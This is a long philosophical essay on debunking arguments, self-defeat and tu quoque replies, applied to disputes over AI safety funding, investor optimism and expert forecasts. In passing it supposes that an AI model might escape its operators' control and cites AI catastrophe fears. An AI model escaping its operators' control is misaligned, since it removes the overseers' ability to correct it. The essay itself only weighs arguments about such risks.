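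Most of us believe that Paris is the capital of France because somebody taught us so, and that is no reason to doubt it. A debunker therefore needs a principle about which origins are harmful, and any such principle is a piece of philosophy. Srinivasan's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Debunkers find a defect in philosophical judgments because of where those judgments came from.
2. To conclude that the judgments are unjustified, they need the principle that any judgment with this defect is unjustified.
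3. That principle is a philosophical judgment too, and whether people accept it depends on their culture and training.
4. So the principle probably has the same defect.
5. So, if the debunkers are right, they aren't justified in accepting their own principle.

She tries this on five versions of debunking.

| Alleged defect | Principle the debunker needs | Trouble for the principle |
|---|---|---|
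| People would make the judgment even if it were false | Such a judgment isn't knowledge | It would lead to scepticism about almost everything |
| We can explain the judgment without mentioning that it is true | Such a judgment is unjustified | Philosophers disagree about what a good explanation has to include |
| We can't explain how judgments of this kind would reliably match the truth | Such judgments are unjustified | Explanations have to stop somewhere, perhaps at good luck |
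| Given its origin, the judgment is no more than 50% likely to be true | Such a judgment is unjustified | People usually have evidence besides a judgment's origin |
| Its origin is strong evidence that a similar method could easily have led to the opposite judgment | People ought to abandon such a judgment | Philosophers disagree about which methods are similar |

The scepticism in the top row comes from an old puzzle about a brain in a vat, which a scientist supplies with experiences just like ours. If you were such a brain, you would still believe that you weren't. So if knowing something requires that you would have noticed if it were false, you don't know that you aren't a brain in a vat, and it seems to follow that you don't know you have hands. Debunkers can't accept this conclusion, because they claim to know a good deal about evolution or culture.

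Srinivasan answers the argument from probability with an example. Mary, who tells the truth exactly half the time, reports that Liz is in Hawaii. Based on her report alone, the chance that Liz is there is 50%. But someone who has just seen Liz in Oxford has better evidence and can ignore the report. The history of a belief about AI is likewise only part of the evidence about whether it is true.

Srinivasan thinks the bottom row is the debunker's best hope. Someone who guesses that 236 and 582 add up to 818 is right, but could easily have got a wrong answer by guessing, so the guess isn't knowledge. Debunkers say philosophers are in a similar position, since people who grew up or trained elsewhere reach opposite conclusions. A philosopher can answer that expert judgment is a different method from an untrained person's hunch. The debunker will reply that it is the same method, used by someone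 with a different upbringing. If we describe methods very broadly, practically no belief is reliable, and if we describe them narrowly enough, every belief is. Srinivasan finds no neutral way to choose a description between these extremes.

Srinivasan's later lecture *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) applies this to her own feminism. A critic says that she owes it to leftist indoctrination and would have believed otherwise with a different education. She answers that her method is to reflect on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, not to believe whatever she was taught. The critic objects that she can call this method better only by assuming that feminism is true. But the critic's description of her method assumes that her feminism isn't knowledge. A safety researcher and a critic could argue in the same circle about whether the researcher's method is to study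 AI systems or to agree with friends, though they could at least observe how the researcher works.

Srinivasan then applies the debunkers' principle to itself. She suspects that a philosopher's opinion of the principle in the bottom row depends heavily on whether the philosopher studied at Oxford early this century. Some debunkers reply that they rely on good scientific practice rather than philosophical intuition. She grants that science supports a general concern for reliability, but scientists have never tested anything as specific as a rule about when to abandon a belief.

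Her argument works because debunkers of philosophy attack a class of judgments that includes their own principle. A critic who attacks only the fear of AI doesn't attack his own principle, because even if safety donors spread the fear, it doesn't follow that they also spread the principle that beliefs spread by interested donors deserve no trust. He can therefore avoid defeating himself by attacking fewer beliefs, provided that his principle applies only where he wants it to.

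### Where the debunking stops

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Guy Kahane doubts that debunkers can usually limit their arguments to the beliefs they want to debunk. He considers arguments that trace a belief to an "off track" process, one that doesn't lead people towards the truth, such as flipping a coin to decide what to believe.

An off-track process in a belief's history debunks the belief only if it explains the belief so fully that it leaves no role for anything that would have led the person to the truth. If Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics, but this doesn't discredit relativity.

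Kahane's main examples come from ethics. Many people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggested that people evolved a horror of close-range violence, and that indirect ways of killing are too recent to trigger it. He and the philosopher Peter Singer used this explanation to argue against the intuition that pushing is wrong and in favour of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most for everyone's welfare.

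Kahane asks why evolution should discredit only that intuition, when it also explains why people care about themselves, why they care about others at all, and why they think pain is bad, which utilitarians believe as firmly as anyone. Singer answers that evolution favoured kindness to relatives and to people who return favours, so the impartial kindness that utilitarians recommend must come from reason. Kahane compares this to advising a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard to count all the grass in the world, because his backyard isn't special. If counting grass was pointless to begin with, counting more of it is no improvement.

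Kahane concludes that evolution may discredit none of our beliefs about value, all of them, or some, but that "some" would probably turn out to be very many. According to *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2020), he is one of several philosophers who deny that good targeted debunking arguments are possible, and if they are right, people should stop using such arguments in ethics.

Kahane acknowledges that the slide has limits. Beliefs about value vary so much between cultures that evolution can't straightforwardly explain them all. He is also writing only about value. He assumes evolution gave people senses that mostly get ordinary facts right, so his argument gives people no reason to doubt what they see an AI system do.

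This problem does affect critics who use history against the safety camp's values. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have seen Singer's utilitarianism as a distorted residue of Christian morality. Nietzsche could have said the same of the ethics camp's concern for marginalised people. A critic who uses such a history to discredit effective altruists' concern for distant strangers has to explain why it doesn't also discredit concern for people harmed by biased software.

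### False, or only unusable

Saying "I am not speaking" aloud proves the statement false. The claim "nobody is justified in believing anything" could still be true when someone says it, but the speaker can't be justified in believing it.

Broad debunking has the second kind of problem. Take the principle that any belief with a social cause is unjustified. If it is true, nobody is justified in believing it, because everyone who believes it got it from books, teachers or colleagues, and so nobody knows it. If it is false, nobody knows it either, because nobody can know something false. The principle may therefore be true, but nobody can know it. Srinivasan similarly says that a self-defeating argument may have a true conclusion, although the person who makes it can't offer anyone a reason to accept it.

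The belief about Paris is a simpler way to show that this principle is false, because that belief has a social cause and is still well justified. So people who reject the principle don't need the argument from self-defeat.

Debunkers can also reply that the principle is their opponents' and that they don't rely on it themselves. Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic, defended his arguments this way and compared himself to someone who climbs a ladder and then kicks it away. As Srinivasan describes Sextus's method, the sceptic borrows premises that an opponent already accepts and shows that, if they are right, the opponent knows nothing. The sceptic suspends judgment about both the premises and the conclusion.

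The ladder reply is easy to use in the dispute over AI. Suppose a safety researcher dismisses every optimist who owns part of an AI company. A critic can apply the same standard to Tallinn and Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic. The researcher must then drop the standard or distrust two of the movement's main donors. It doesn't matter whether the standard would discredit the critic too, since the critic never accepted it. Most people who tell Sacks that his own optimism fails his test are also using the ladder reply, because they don't accept the test.

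So a charge of self-defeat doesn't refute a debunker whose opponents do hold the standard in question. Srinivasan says such opponents would have to find a more stable view of what knowledge requires. One such view, which she explores without endorsing, is that knowing some things requires the luck of the right upbringing.

But the ladder does less for critics of AI safety than they want. It works only on people who hold the standard, and they can respond by giving it up. Sextus was also content to suspend judgment about everything, so he could kick his ladder away. But Sacks wanted Americans to be more hopeful about AI and Gebru wants them to attend to its present harms, and people who had suspended all judgment would do neither.

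### Would they have believed it anyway?

A debunker who wants to keep using a principle has to narrow it. One way is to distrust a belief only if people would have held it even if it were false. Philosophers call such a belief insensitive to the truth. For example, followers who believe an influencer's recommendation hold an insensitive belief if the influencer would have recommended whatever the client paid for.

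A rule that discredits every insensitive belief, meaning one we would still hold if it were false, discredits too much. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (Egeland 2022) quotes an example from the philosopher Roger White. A jury has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and DNA evidence against a defendant. If conspirators had framed him by planting it all, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and still believed that nobody framed him. Their belief is therefore insensitive, but they are surely justified in holding it.

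In the seminar handout *Genealogy of Belief*, Srinivasan (2015) considers whether debunkers could avoid sweeping scepticism by saying that people sometimes know one thing without knowing what follows from it. But then they might have to say that people know Pharaoh treated the Hebrews badly because slavery is bad, even though nobody knows that slavery is bad. The belief about Pharaoh is sensitive to the facts, presumably because people wouldn't condemn him if he had left the Hebrews free.

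A related test is whether a person could easily have been wrong, but Korman and Locke show that it fails to discredit some beliefs that it should. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician telling him that somebody had proved it. He then learns that his informant belonged to a society of Fermat's descendants, who know nothing about any proof and spread the story to profit from the theorem's good reputation. They had singled Fred out, and they always convince their targets. Fred should clearly give up his belief. Yet he couldn't easily have been wrong, because a mathematical truth couldn't have been false and the society would have persuaded him of it anyway.

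Forecasts about AI aren't mathematical truths, so Fred's case is less of a problem for them. It is still useful to ask people in any camp whether they would have held their belief even if it were false. But the jury example shows that the answer can be yes even for a well-justified belief.

### What people treat as a reason

Korman and Locke look instead for an explanatory connection between a belief and the facts. The simplest condition would require the fact to help explain the belief, but they reject it because it fails for beliefs about the future. Sonny believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, and tomorrow's sunrise can't explain what he believes today.

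This matters a great deal for AI because the dispute is largely about the future. Whether or not AI causes a catastrophe in 2040, the outcome won't explain what anybody believed in 2026, including an investor's confidence. The simple condition would therefore discredit every forecast, whoever made it.

On Korman and Locke's final proposal, a belief loses its justification when the person isn't entitled to think that the facts they treat as reasons support it, given everything else the person ought to believe. Sonny keeps his justification because past sunrises support his belief. Sonya is in a lit room, sees a switch marked "lights" in the "on" position, and concludes that the overhead lights are on. She loses her justification when she learns that the switch controls a different room. The lights may well be on, and may even be what lets her see the switch, but her reason was the position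 of the switch, which no longer supports her belief.

Someone who fears AI only because of a newspaper article may be in Sonya's position once they learn who paid for the article. That doesn't apply to someone who fears AI because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and a critic would have to argue that the break-in is poor evidence about what more capable systems will do.

In a footnote, Korman and Locke leave aside whether explanatory conditions defeat themselves. Their own condition looks fairly safe from this objection. They support it with cases like Sonya's, so a critic would have to show that those cases don't support it.

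### Possible error and probable error

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world, while those at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Katia Vavova uses his case to ask when such a discovery should change someone's mind.

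She imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden messages in the video primed half the participants to interpret the data that way. You can't dismiss this by reasoning that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the half that wasn't primed. You now have evidence of about a 50% chance that the messages distorted your judgment. The experimenters could conceivably have been primed too, but they have no evidence of it and needn't worry.

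Vavova concludes from this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To be independent, the reason must set aside the belief in question and the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, that people should revise unless they have good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken, because a sceptic can question all of someone's beliefs at once and leave them nothing independent to answer with. Her own rule applies only when there is evidence of an ordinary mistake.

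It can still weaken beliefs on both sides of a dispute. Suppose two equally able students start with no opinion about AI. One joins an effective-altruist group and comes to fear extinction, while the other joins a laboratory that audits software and comes to find that fear absurd. Each thinks the other's group was just as good a place to learn about AI, and that they would have swapped opinions if they had swapped places. By Vavova's reasoning about Cohen, both should become less confident. This parity argument would succeed without defeating itself. But if one student has separate grounds for thinking the other's group punishes dissent, that student has less reason to revise.

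Srinivasan describes a case that counts against the demand for independence. In it, you discover that Robert, a friend whose judgment you have always trusted, thinks homosexuality is immoral, and no argument changes his mind. You would probably conclude that his judgment on this subject is impaired, and your only reason would be that he is wrong about it. Korman and Locke likewise think it is acceptable to use a belief to assess its own origins, unless someone has already shown that the belief is suspect.

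Robert's case is persuasive because it concerns a deep moral conviction, where people may have nothing more basic to appeal to. Forecasts about AI are more like the data on pet therapy, since people can usually check some of the evidence again. A safety researcher who says the movement must be reliable because it is right about AI makes the same mistake as the participant who claims to have been in the lucky half.

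In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief worries someone but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that such a discovery can still matter. A researcher who learns that a friend of a donor chose her topic may be in a gray case. She has no good reason to abandon her results, but it would be sensible to ask someone outside her circle to check them.

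### Doing without a general principle

Egeland thinks that philosophers have failed to find the condition that makes debunking work because there isn't one. He offers a schema that uses only ordinary requirements for a justified belief:

1. Someone believes a claim for certain reasons.
2. Either they aren't good reasons, or other information defeats them, or the belief isn't properly based on them.
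3. So that person's belief is unjustified.

If Bengio came to fear AI because he wanted to feel important, as Gebru suggested, then he had no good reason for the fear. If someone trusted an influencer and then learns who was paying the influencer, that information defeats a reason that had been good enough. In the remaining case, a researcher cites good test results but doesn't properly base the belief on them, though Egeland warns that philosophers disagree about whether this can happen.

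One of his reasons for thinking that no special principle exists is that philosophers have discussed debunking since ancient Greece without agreeing on one. That is weak evidence, since they disagree about most things. But his schema makes self-defeat easier to avoid, because it contains no sweeping claim about social causes that an opponent could turn against the critic, although a determined sceptic could still dispute what counts as a good reason. The schema also makes debunking much more work. A critic has to find out what a particular person's reasons are and what is wrong with them, and discrediting one believer doesn't discredit another who has better reasons.

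### Three principles and four claims

We can see how much a critic has to prove by applying three principles to three claims: that AI could cause a catastrophe, that the fear of such a catastrophe is ideology, and that AI is safe. We then apply each principle to itself.

If we should distrust any belief with a social cause, we should distrust every position in this debate, including the principle itself. Safety researchers learned to fear AI partly from colleagues and from work that donors paid for. Their critics learned to recognise ideology from teachers and books. Optimists talk to other optimists, many of whom own shares. Anyone who accepts the principle also learned it from someone. Because the principle discredits all four beliefs regardless of what the grant records or test results show, it can't help anyone decide between them.

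A narrower principle is to distrust a belief if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. To apply this to the fear of catastrophe, we need to know what would have happened if AI systems had behaved well in tests. If funders would have buried the results, the fear looks suspect. If researchers would have published them and worried less, that part of their belief responds to the facts. The step from test results to extinction is harder to assess, because systems might misbehave in the same tests even if people were going to keep control of them. To apply the principle to the claim that this fear is ideology, we need to ask whether critics would have noticed if the fear had come from evidence. A critic who dismisses every finding by naming its funder would not have noticed. For the claim that AI is safe, we need to know whether investors would have changed their minds after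 worse results.

This narrower principle is awkward to apply to itself. Philosophers usually think that a principle about justification, if true, is necessarily true, so it makes little sense to ask what people would have believed if it were false. Srinivasan instead asks whether people could easily have come to believe the opposite by a similar method. The evidence on this is mixed. In a survey she cites, 22.6% of undergraduates accepted or leaned towards scepticism about the external world, compared with 7.1% of faculty and others with doctorates, so opinions about knowledge vary with training. But a larger study she mentions suggests, contrary to an earlier finding, that people from different cultures agree about a famous test case for knowledge.

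A critic could instead distrust a belief only when nothing supports it apart from the suspect source. Without any of the work that safety donors paid for, the break-in at Hugging Face still supports some fear of AI, as do any similar results from people those donors didn't fund. The forecast of extinction has less support left. Without the critics' theories about ideology, public records still show who paid whom, but they don't show that people would otherwise have been calm. The industry's claims about safety also have some independent support, because people have used AI for years without a catastrophe, though that is better evidence about existing systems than about more capable ones.

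The principle itself has hardly any support if we set aside philosophers' judgments about imaginary cases, which are their main evidence for such principles. Vavova's rule is easier to defend, because philosophers may keep believing it until they have good reason to think they are mistaken. If they learned that equally good philosophy departments regularly taught opposite views of it, they would have to become less confident in it, but not give it up.

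The money argument can therefore avoid defeating itself if Sacks restricts it to money that would have spread a belief whether or not the belief was true. People with no stake in AI accept something like this restricted premise when they agree that Nysha should stop trusting her butterfly book, so the premise's appeal doesn't depend on venture capitalists. But Sacks would then need evidence that the safety donors' money was of this kind, and a safety researcher could fairly ask him whether investors would have become any less optimistic if AI systems had kept turning out to be dangerous.

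## What a tu quoque reply can establish

A safety researcher who asks Sacks whether investors would ever have changed their minds is asking him to meet his own standard. Logic textbooks class this kind of reply as a fallacy. Philosophers who study everyday argument have since found that a critic's inconsistency can show several things, though not that the criticism is false.

### The textbook fallacy

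Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, recalls Canadian officials who urged people to spend their winter holiday money at home, then flew to Florida and the Caribbean themselves. An angry taxpayer might reason like this:

1. The officials say that Canadians should holiday in Canada.
2. The officials don't holiday in Canada.
3. So it is false that Canadians should holiday in Canada.

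The conclusion doesn't follow. Whether the advice was good depended on how holiday spending affects the country, and that effect would have been the same if the officials had stayed at home.

Govier doubts that many people argue so crudely. She thinks the taxpayer is more likely to mean that the officials don't take their own advice seriously, so nobody else need take it seriously from them. On this reading, the officials haven't given anyone a good reason to holiday in Canada, but an economist still could. Govier offers this version tentatively because it relies on assumptions about trust and integrity that she doesn't work out.

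The limits of such replies have been familiar for two centuries. Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* (1826) discusses a sportsman who, when accused of cruelty for killing hares and trout for fun, asks why his accuser eats mutton and beef. Whately thought this showed at most that a meat-eater couldn't consistently condemn him. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan thought it didn't show even that, since a fair comparison would need an accuser who worked as a butcher for amusement. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* cites the term "illicit metabasis" for the related mistake of arguing from one opponent's commitments and then claiming to have proved the conclusion to everybody else. The sportsman's reply, for example, gives a vegetarian no reason to stop thinking him cruel.

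Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* quotes Douglas Walton's warning that many so-called fallacies are sometimes not bad arguments. Walton and John Woods held that a charge of inconsistency can shift the burden of proof. The officials would then have to explain their flights before they could expect anyone to keep listening. Govier complained that Woods and Walton hadn't said which charges shift the burden, or why.

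### What hypocrisy is evidence of

*Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin 2008) supplies many of the missing conditions. Its main example is a father who smokes and tells his son not to. The son may reasonably treat his father's behaviour as a better guide to his father's beliefs than his words. If the father doesn't believe smoking is dangerous, his warning is poor evidence that it is.

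Aikin limits this inference in several ways. The circumstances have to be alike, so a child can't call a parent a hypocrite for staying up later, because adults need less sleep. One lapse isn't enough, since a vegetarian who once gave in at a barbecue may be sincere but weak-willed. The word and the deed also have to be close in time, because an atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind. The same limit on timing applies to anyone who answers Torres by pointing out that Torres used to be a longtermist.

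If the inference succeeds and the speaker turns out to be insincere, the listener loses the speaker's testimony as evidence but gains no evidence against the claim. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An insider who warns about 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones then warns about this one. Out of 1,000 such systems, he would warn about 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so his warning raises the chance of danger to 80 in 170, or about 47%. If she then learns that he would have given the warning in any case, to help his career, it is not evidence either way, and she should go back to 10%. She has no reason to go lower, just as Nysha's discovery about her butterfly book gave her no reason to think that Namibia had no monarchs.

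Aikin argues that signs of a speaker's insincerity or incompetence are a fair reason for suspicion, even when the speaker gives arguments that could be judged without trusting anyone. A listener who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell a good argument from one built on selected evidence. This seems right, but it makes the value of a tu quoque depend on who is listening. Learning that a safety test's author owns shares is of little use to an engineer who can rerun the test, but of more use to a senator who can't.

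Incompetence in one area is also weak evidence of incompetence in another. Aikin mentions William Bennett, an American politician known for writing about virtue, who turned out to gamble for high stakes. Critics thought this destroyed his moral authority. Aikin thinks they went too far, because Bennett had mostly criticised dishonesty, disloyalty and cowardice.

When people don't practise what they preach, that may also show that nobody could. The conservative writer Peter Schweizer asked how liberals' prescriptions could work for everyone else if they didn't work for liberals. If people with every motive and resource to follow a plan still don't follow it, it may be too demanding. Al Gore's opponents have used this argument against him because he campaigns on global warming but travels by plane.

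Aikin answers with the example of a train robbery. If all the passengers rush the robber, they will overpower him, but anyone who rushes him alone will be shot. A passenger who urges everyone to attack but stays seated when nobody moves is not a hypocrite. Gore likewise wants governments and industries to act together, and giving up flying by himself would be a large sacrifice that changed very little. Aikin also argues that Gore's flights support Gore's point, because they show how few alternatives to flying exist. He calls this move "tu quoque judo". The smoking father can use it too, because his failure to quit is good evidence that cigarettes are addictive.

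The move can be abused, though, because it works only when the obstacle the speaker complains about is what stops them. Gore may have taken some flights because he had no good alternative and others because he liked comfort. The flights he took for comfort are not evidence about the state of the railways.

### Principles that people apply selectively

In other cases, inconsistency shows that people don't accept the principle they have stated. Govier describes aldermen in Calgary who told the city's outdoor workers that wages had to stay low to control inflation. The workers struck for seven weeks and settled for a raise of 7.5% to 8%. A year later, the aldermen voted themselves a 48% raise. They evidently didn't believe that everyone's pay had to stay low, and the workers could fairly ask what they did believe. Their inconsistency doesn't show that low wages fail to control inflation.

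*Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments* (Lumer 2011) describes the traditional view that a tu quoque is a legitimate request for consistency but not a good argument. *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* (Barceló Aspeitia 2020) argues that consistency is often beside the point. One of its examples comes from the television drama *The Good Wife*, in which a wedding planner refuses to work for a gay couple because her religion condemns homosexuality. A lawyer gets her to admit that in the past year she has planned two weddings for divorced people, even though Jesus explicitly condemned divorce.

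The planner could become consistent by promising to turn away divorced people from now on. That wouldn't satisfy the lawyer, because she wants to know why the planner's strictness began with a gay couple. She suspects that the real reason is prejudice and that religion is a pretext. Barceló Aspeitia argues that such a question is fair when there are good grounds for the suspicion, and that suspicion needs less evidence than belief. When there are no good grounds, he calls the question a whataboutism and says it is likely to distract people or start a new quarrel.

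A commentator who has spent a year writing about Moskovitz's AI grants without mentioning the chip makers' lobbying could answer a charge of inconsistency by writing one article about Nvidia. Readers might still wonder why he took so long. If they find that he dislikes regulation, they have learned why he chose his subject, but they need other evidence to judge whether he got the grants right.

### What about the other harm?

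Many replies that begin "what about" don't accuse the speaker of anything. In the usual pattern, according to O'Connell's *Whataboutery* (2020), one person condemns something, and another says we ought also to condemn something else that is equally bad. O'Connell thinks that when this reply is a fallacy, it is a red herring, meaning a change of subject.

In *What About Whataboutism?*, Casey and Aikin (2024) discuss an example from the Troubles in Northern Ireland, in which someone condemns the IRA and is asked, "What about Bloody Sunday?", the day in 1972 when British soldiers shot unarmed civilians. The person who condemned the IRA may never have defended the soldiers, so there may be no hypocrisy to expose. Casey and Aikin think the question is about whether that person has considered all the relevant evidence. They also draw on the philosopher Tracy Bowell's 2023 account, which accepts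 that some whataboutisms are reasonable but finds that others change the subject, dismiss a harm because a worse one exists, or wrongly imply that people can't attend to two concerns at once.

Casey and Aikin separate good uses of such replies from bad ones by starting from the idea that a reason for doing something is a reason for doing it rather than something else. If you carry Tiny Tim out of a burning house when you could just as easily have carried Tiny Tom out too, "What about Tom?" is a serious objection. But when a woman in an online neighbourhood group asked drivers to look out for cyclists, a neighbour asked about cyclists who ride on the sidewalk. His question was irrelevant to her request because drivers should look out for cyclists whether or not some of them ride on the sidewalk.

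The ethics camp often asks about the people whom AI harms now. Whether that question is relevant depends on what a safety group is arguing. If the group wants most of a government's research budget for AI, work on discrimination and lost jobs competes for the same money, and a minister should ask about it. If the group says only that a certain model might escape its operators' control, present harms have no bearing on whether that is true. A safety researcher who answers a study of biased hiring software with "What about extinction?" makes the same mistake.

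Even relevant questions can mislead people when there are enough of them. Casey and Aikin imagine a couple discussing whether to buy a dishwasher. One asks about the price, heat, noise, water, electricity bill, residue on the glasses, and the evenings they will no longer spend drying dishes together. Each objection is small, but the number of them makes the case for the dishwasher look weak before anyone has weighed them.

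### Who may condemn

People who say "look who's talking" are sometimes disputing the accuser's right to make the accusation, which philosophers call standing, rather than the accusation itself. G. A. Cohen, who worried that he held his views because he had gone to Oxford, wrote an influential discussion of standing, *Casting the First Stone* (2006). It opens with Zvi Shtauber, Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom, telling the BBC in 2003 that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians.

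Without defending terrorism, Cohen asked whether a spokesman for Israel was in a position to condemn it. He thought a critic could lose standing by having done something as bad or worse, or by sharing responsibility for the act. A critic can share responsibility without having done anything similar. For example, a landlord who cuts off a tenant's heating is badly placed to complain when the tenant burns the furniture to keep warm, even if the landlord has never burned any furniture himself.

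An AI company could be in the landlord's position. If it complains that competition leaves too little time for safety tests, rivals can point out that its own product launches helped start the race. But the complaint may still be true, and for anyone deciding whether to require the tests, that matters more than whether the company is entitled to complain.

A critic who lacks standing to condemn an act may still be right about it, because condemning involves more than stating facts. According to Barceló Aspeitia's summary of the legal philosopher Ori Herstein, someone who condemns an act offers reasons against it and also directs the other person to respond to them. If the critic lacks standing, the other person may ignore the direction, but the reasons are as good as before. A thief accused by another thief can tell him to mind his own business, but he needs a different answer if an honest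 neighbour makes the same accusation.

Critics can also easily regain some standing by admitting that they are the last people who should be making the criticism. A safety researcher who owns Anthropic shares might do so before complaining about OpenAI's investors. The admission removes most of the force of a tu quoque reply, which suggests that the force came from the critic's pretence of innocence.

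A later paper with the same main title as Cohen's, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen himself had no standing to condemn Israel, because his condemnation was ungrounded and motivated by anger. Lack of grounds would give readers a reason to doubt the condemnation, but anger alone would not, because an angry person can still be right about the facts.

### Companions in guilt

Moral philosophers have a respectable form of "you too" that ignores the critic's character altogether. Cowie (2018), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, explains how it works. Some philosophers hold that nothing is right or wrong, because moral facts would have to give people reasons to act whatever they wanted, and they think that nothing could do that. Their opponents reply:

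1. If nothing can give people reasons regardless of what they want, evidence can't give them reasons to believe anything.
2. But evidence does give people reasons to believe things.
3. So something can give people reasons regardless of what they want, and this objection to moral facts fails.

Cowie asks two questions about such arguments. The first is whether the companion shares the supposed defect. Perhaps a reason for belief is more like a reason to move your queen in chess, which binds you only if you want to win. The second is how much we would lose by giving up the companion. We would lose a great deal by giving up all reasons for belief, since nobody would then have a reason to believe the argument against morality.

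Faced with these arguments, most people would rather drop the principle than give up the companion, but a stubborn opponent can keep the principle and give up both beliefs. Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer, for example, accept that there are no reasons for belief of this kind, though Olson tries to make this easier to accept by saying that there can still be evidence. The form of the argument doesn't rule out this response. It also doesn't show what was wrong with the original objection, only that something must be wrong with it if the companion is sound.

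Another limit is that defeating one argument for a view doesn't defeat the view, because there may be other arguments for it. This objection, from the philosopher Richard Joyce, appears in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the essay collection *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*. If the safety camp made Sacks give up his argument about donors, he could still argue that AI systems are too unreliable to overpower anybody.

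The standard reply to Sacks is that venture capitalists' optimism about AI is as open to debunking as the fear of it. Cowie's question about what we lose by giving up both views explains why this reply often disappoints the people who make it. A reader with no stake in the matter can give up both with little difficulty, and may well decide that everyone in the dispute has been bought.

Medicine would be a better comparison. Drug companies pay for many of the trials that show whether new drugs work, so anyone who distrusts every belief that funders with a financial stake have helped to spread must also distrust a good deal of medicine, which few people are willing to do. Sacks could answer that regulators inspect drug trials, and that nobody inspects research on AI risk so closely. That might be a good answer, but it would replace his complaint about who pays for the research with a complaint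 about how well anybody checks it, which is more useful to argue about.

### Four questions to ask

These distinctions suggest four questions about any exchange in which someone answers a criticism with "you too":

1. Does the original charge rest on a general principle? If it only reports that a certain donor paid for a certain article, there may be nothing to turn round.
2. Does that principle cover the critic, in circumstances that are really similar?
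3. Does the charge depend on trusting the critic, or can people check it for themselves?
4. Is the reply offered instead of an answer to the charge, or alongside one?

If the answers to the first two questions are both yes, the critic must drop the principle, narrow it, or accept what it implies about him. The answer to the third determines whether his failings weaken the charge itself. The answer to the fourth doesn't affect whether the reply is correct, but it shows whether anyone has yet dealt with the criticism.

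Sacks, one of the optimists, complains about donors, and Johnston replies by pointing to the industry's money. The reply succeeds because the complaint needs a general principle that also covers investors. But the grants are on record, so Sacks's list of donors doesn't depend on his honesty, and Johnston's reply leaves open whether the donors' money distorted anything.

The most familiar tu quoque against the safety camp is that Anthropic funds a campaign for binding rules on the most advanced AI while building such AI itself. This fails as an objection to the rules. They rest on the general principle that the law should bind every company that builds such AI, and Anthropic would break that principle if it sought an exemption for itself. It doesn't break the principle by building AI before the law exists, just as Aikin's passenger doesn't break his by staying in his seat.

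A tu quoque reply is stronger where people have to take the company's word. If Dario Amodei says that AI is extremely dangerous and only his staff have seen the evidence, a listener may fairly wonder whether someone who believed that would sell it. Anthropic's defenders can answer that it builds AI because others would do so anyway, and that this is why everyone needs rules. That answer is plausible for a small company, but less so for one of the few firms big enough to affect how fast everybody else moves.

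The skeptic Jim Stewartson dismisses fears about AI safety as industry hype. A safety researcher might reply that Stewartson wins followers by saying so. His charge most naturally rests on the principle that we should discount warnings that help a company sell its products. That principle doesn't apply to Stewartson, who has no known ties to the industry. The researcher needs a wider principle, that nobody who gains attention from a claim deserves trust, and this would apply to the researcher too. The reply fails because it doesn't answer the charge, which doesn't depend on trusting Stewartson. It would have been better to reply that a warning can help sell a product and still be true.

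A tu quoque can succeed while the original charge still stands, as a case from the ethics camp shows. Loi and colleagues object to expert surveys about human-level AI because they rest on personal judgment, yet their own estimate of the danger from eroding democracy is no better founded. A longtermist could fairly say that they do what they condemn. Because their principle is general, it also applies to their own estimate, which they should either withdraw or label as opinion.

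But a tu quoque reply doesn't make the surveys more reliable. Readers can check the objection without trusting Loi and colleagues, and the experts' forecasts would be just as uncertain if the critics had never made a forecast themselves. A longtermist who only replies "you too" has shown that the critics are inconsistent but hasn't answered their objection. To answer it, the longtermist would have to show that these experts have a good record on similar questions, or give reasons for the forecast that don't depend on the experts' opinion.

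## How far interests shape each camp's conclusions

Both sides of a dispute can have interests without being equally biased. If donors' money had greatly inflated the safety camp's forecasts while investors' money had barely affected the optimists' views, readers would have good reason to discount the safety camp's forecasts more, and the reply "you too" would be true but misleading. Medical researchers have measured how far sponsors' interests shift conclusions in their field, which gives a rough idea of what to expect with AI.

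### Sponsors in medicine

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published the best-known measurement of how trial results differ by funder in 2017. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that Andreas Lundh and his colleagues combined 75 earlier studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials. A typical study took the trials of one class of drugs or devices, sorted them by funder, and compared the results. Industry-funded trials were about 27% more likely to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 60 out of 100 independently funded trials reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 out of 100 industry-funded trials would.

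By the usual checks, the sponsored trials were about as well run as the others, and they did better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment, so careless methods don't explain the gap. A company can help its product in other ways, such as testing it against a weak rival, leaving disappointing trials unpublished, or writing a more favorable conclusion than the figures support. Some of the gap may not be bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials they have good reason to expect to win.

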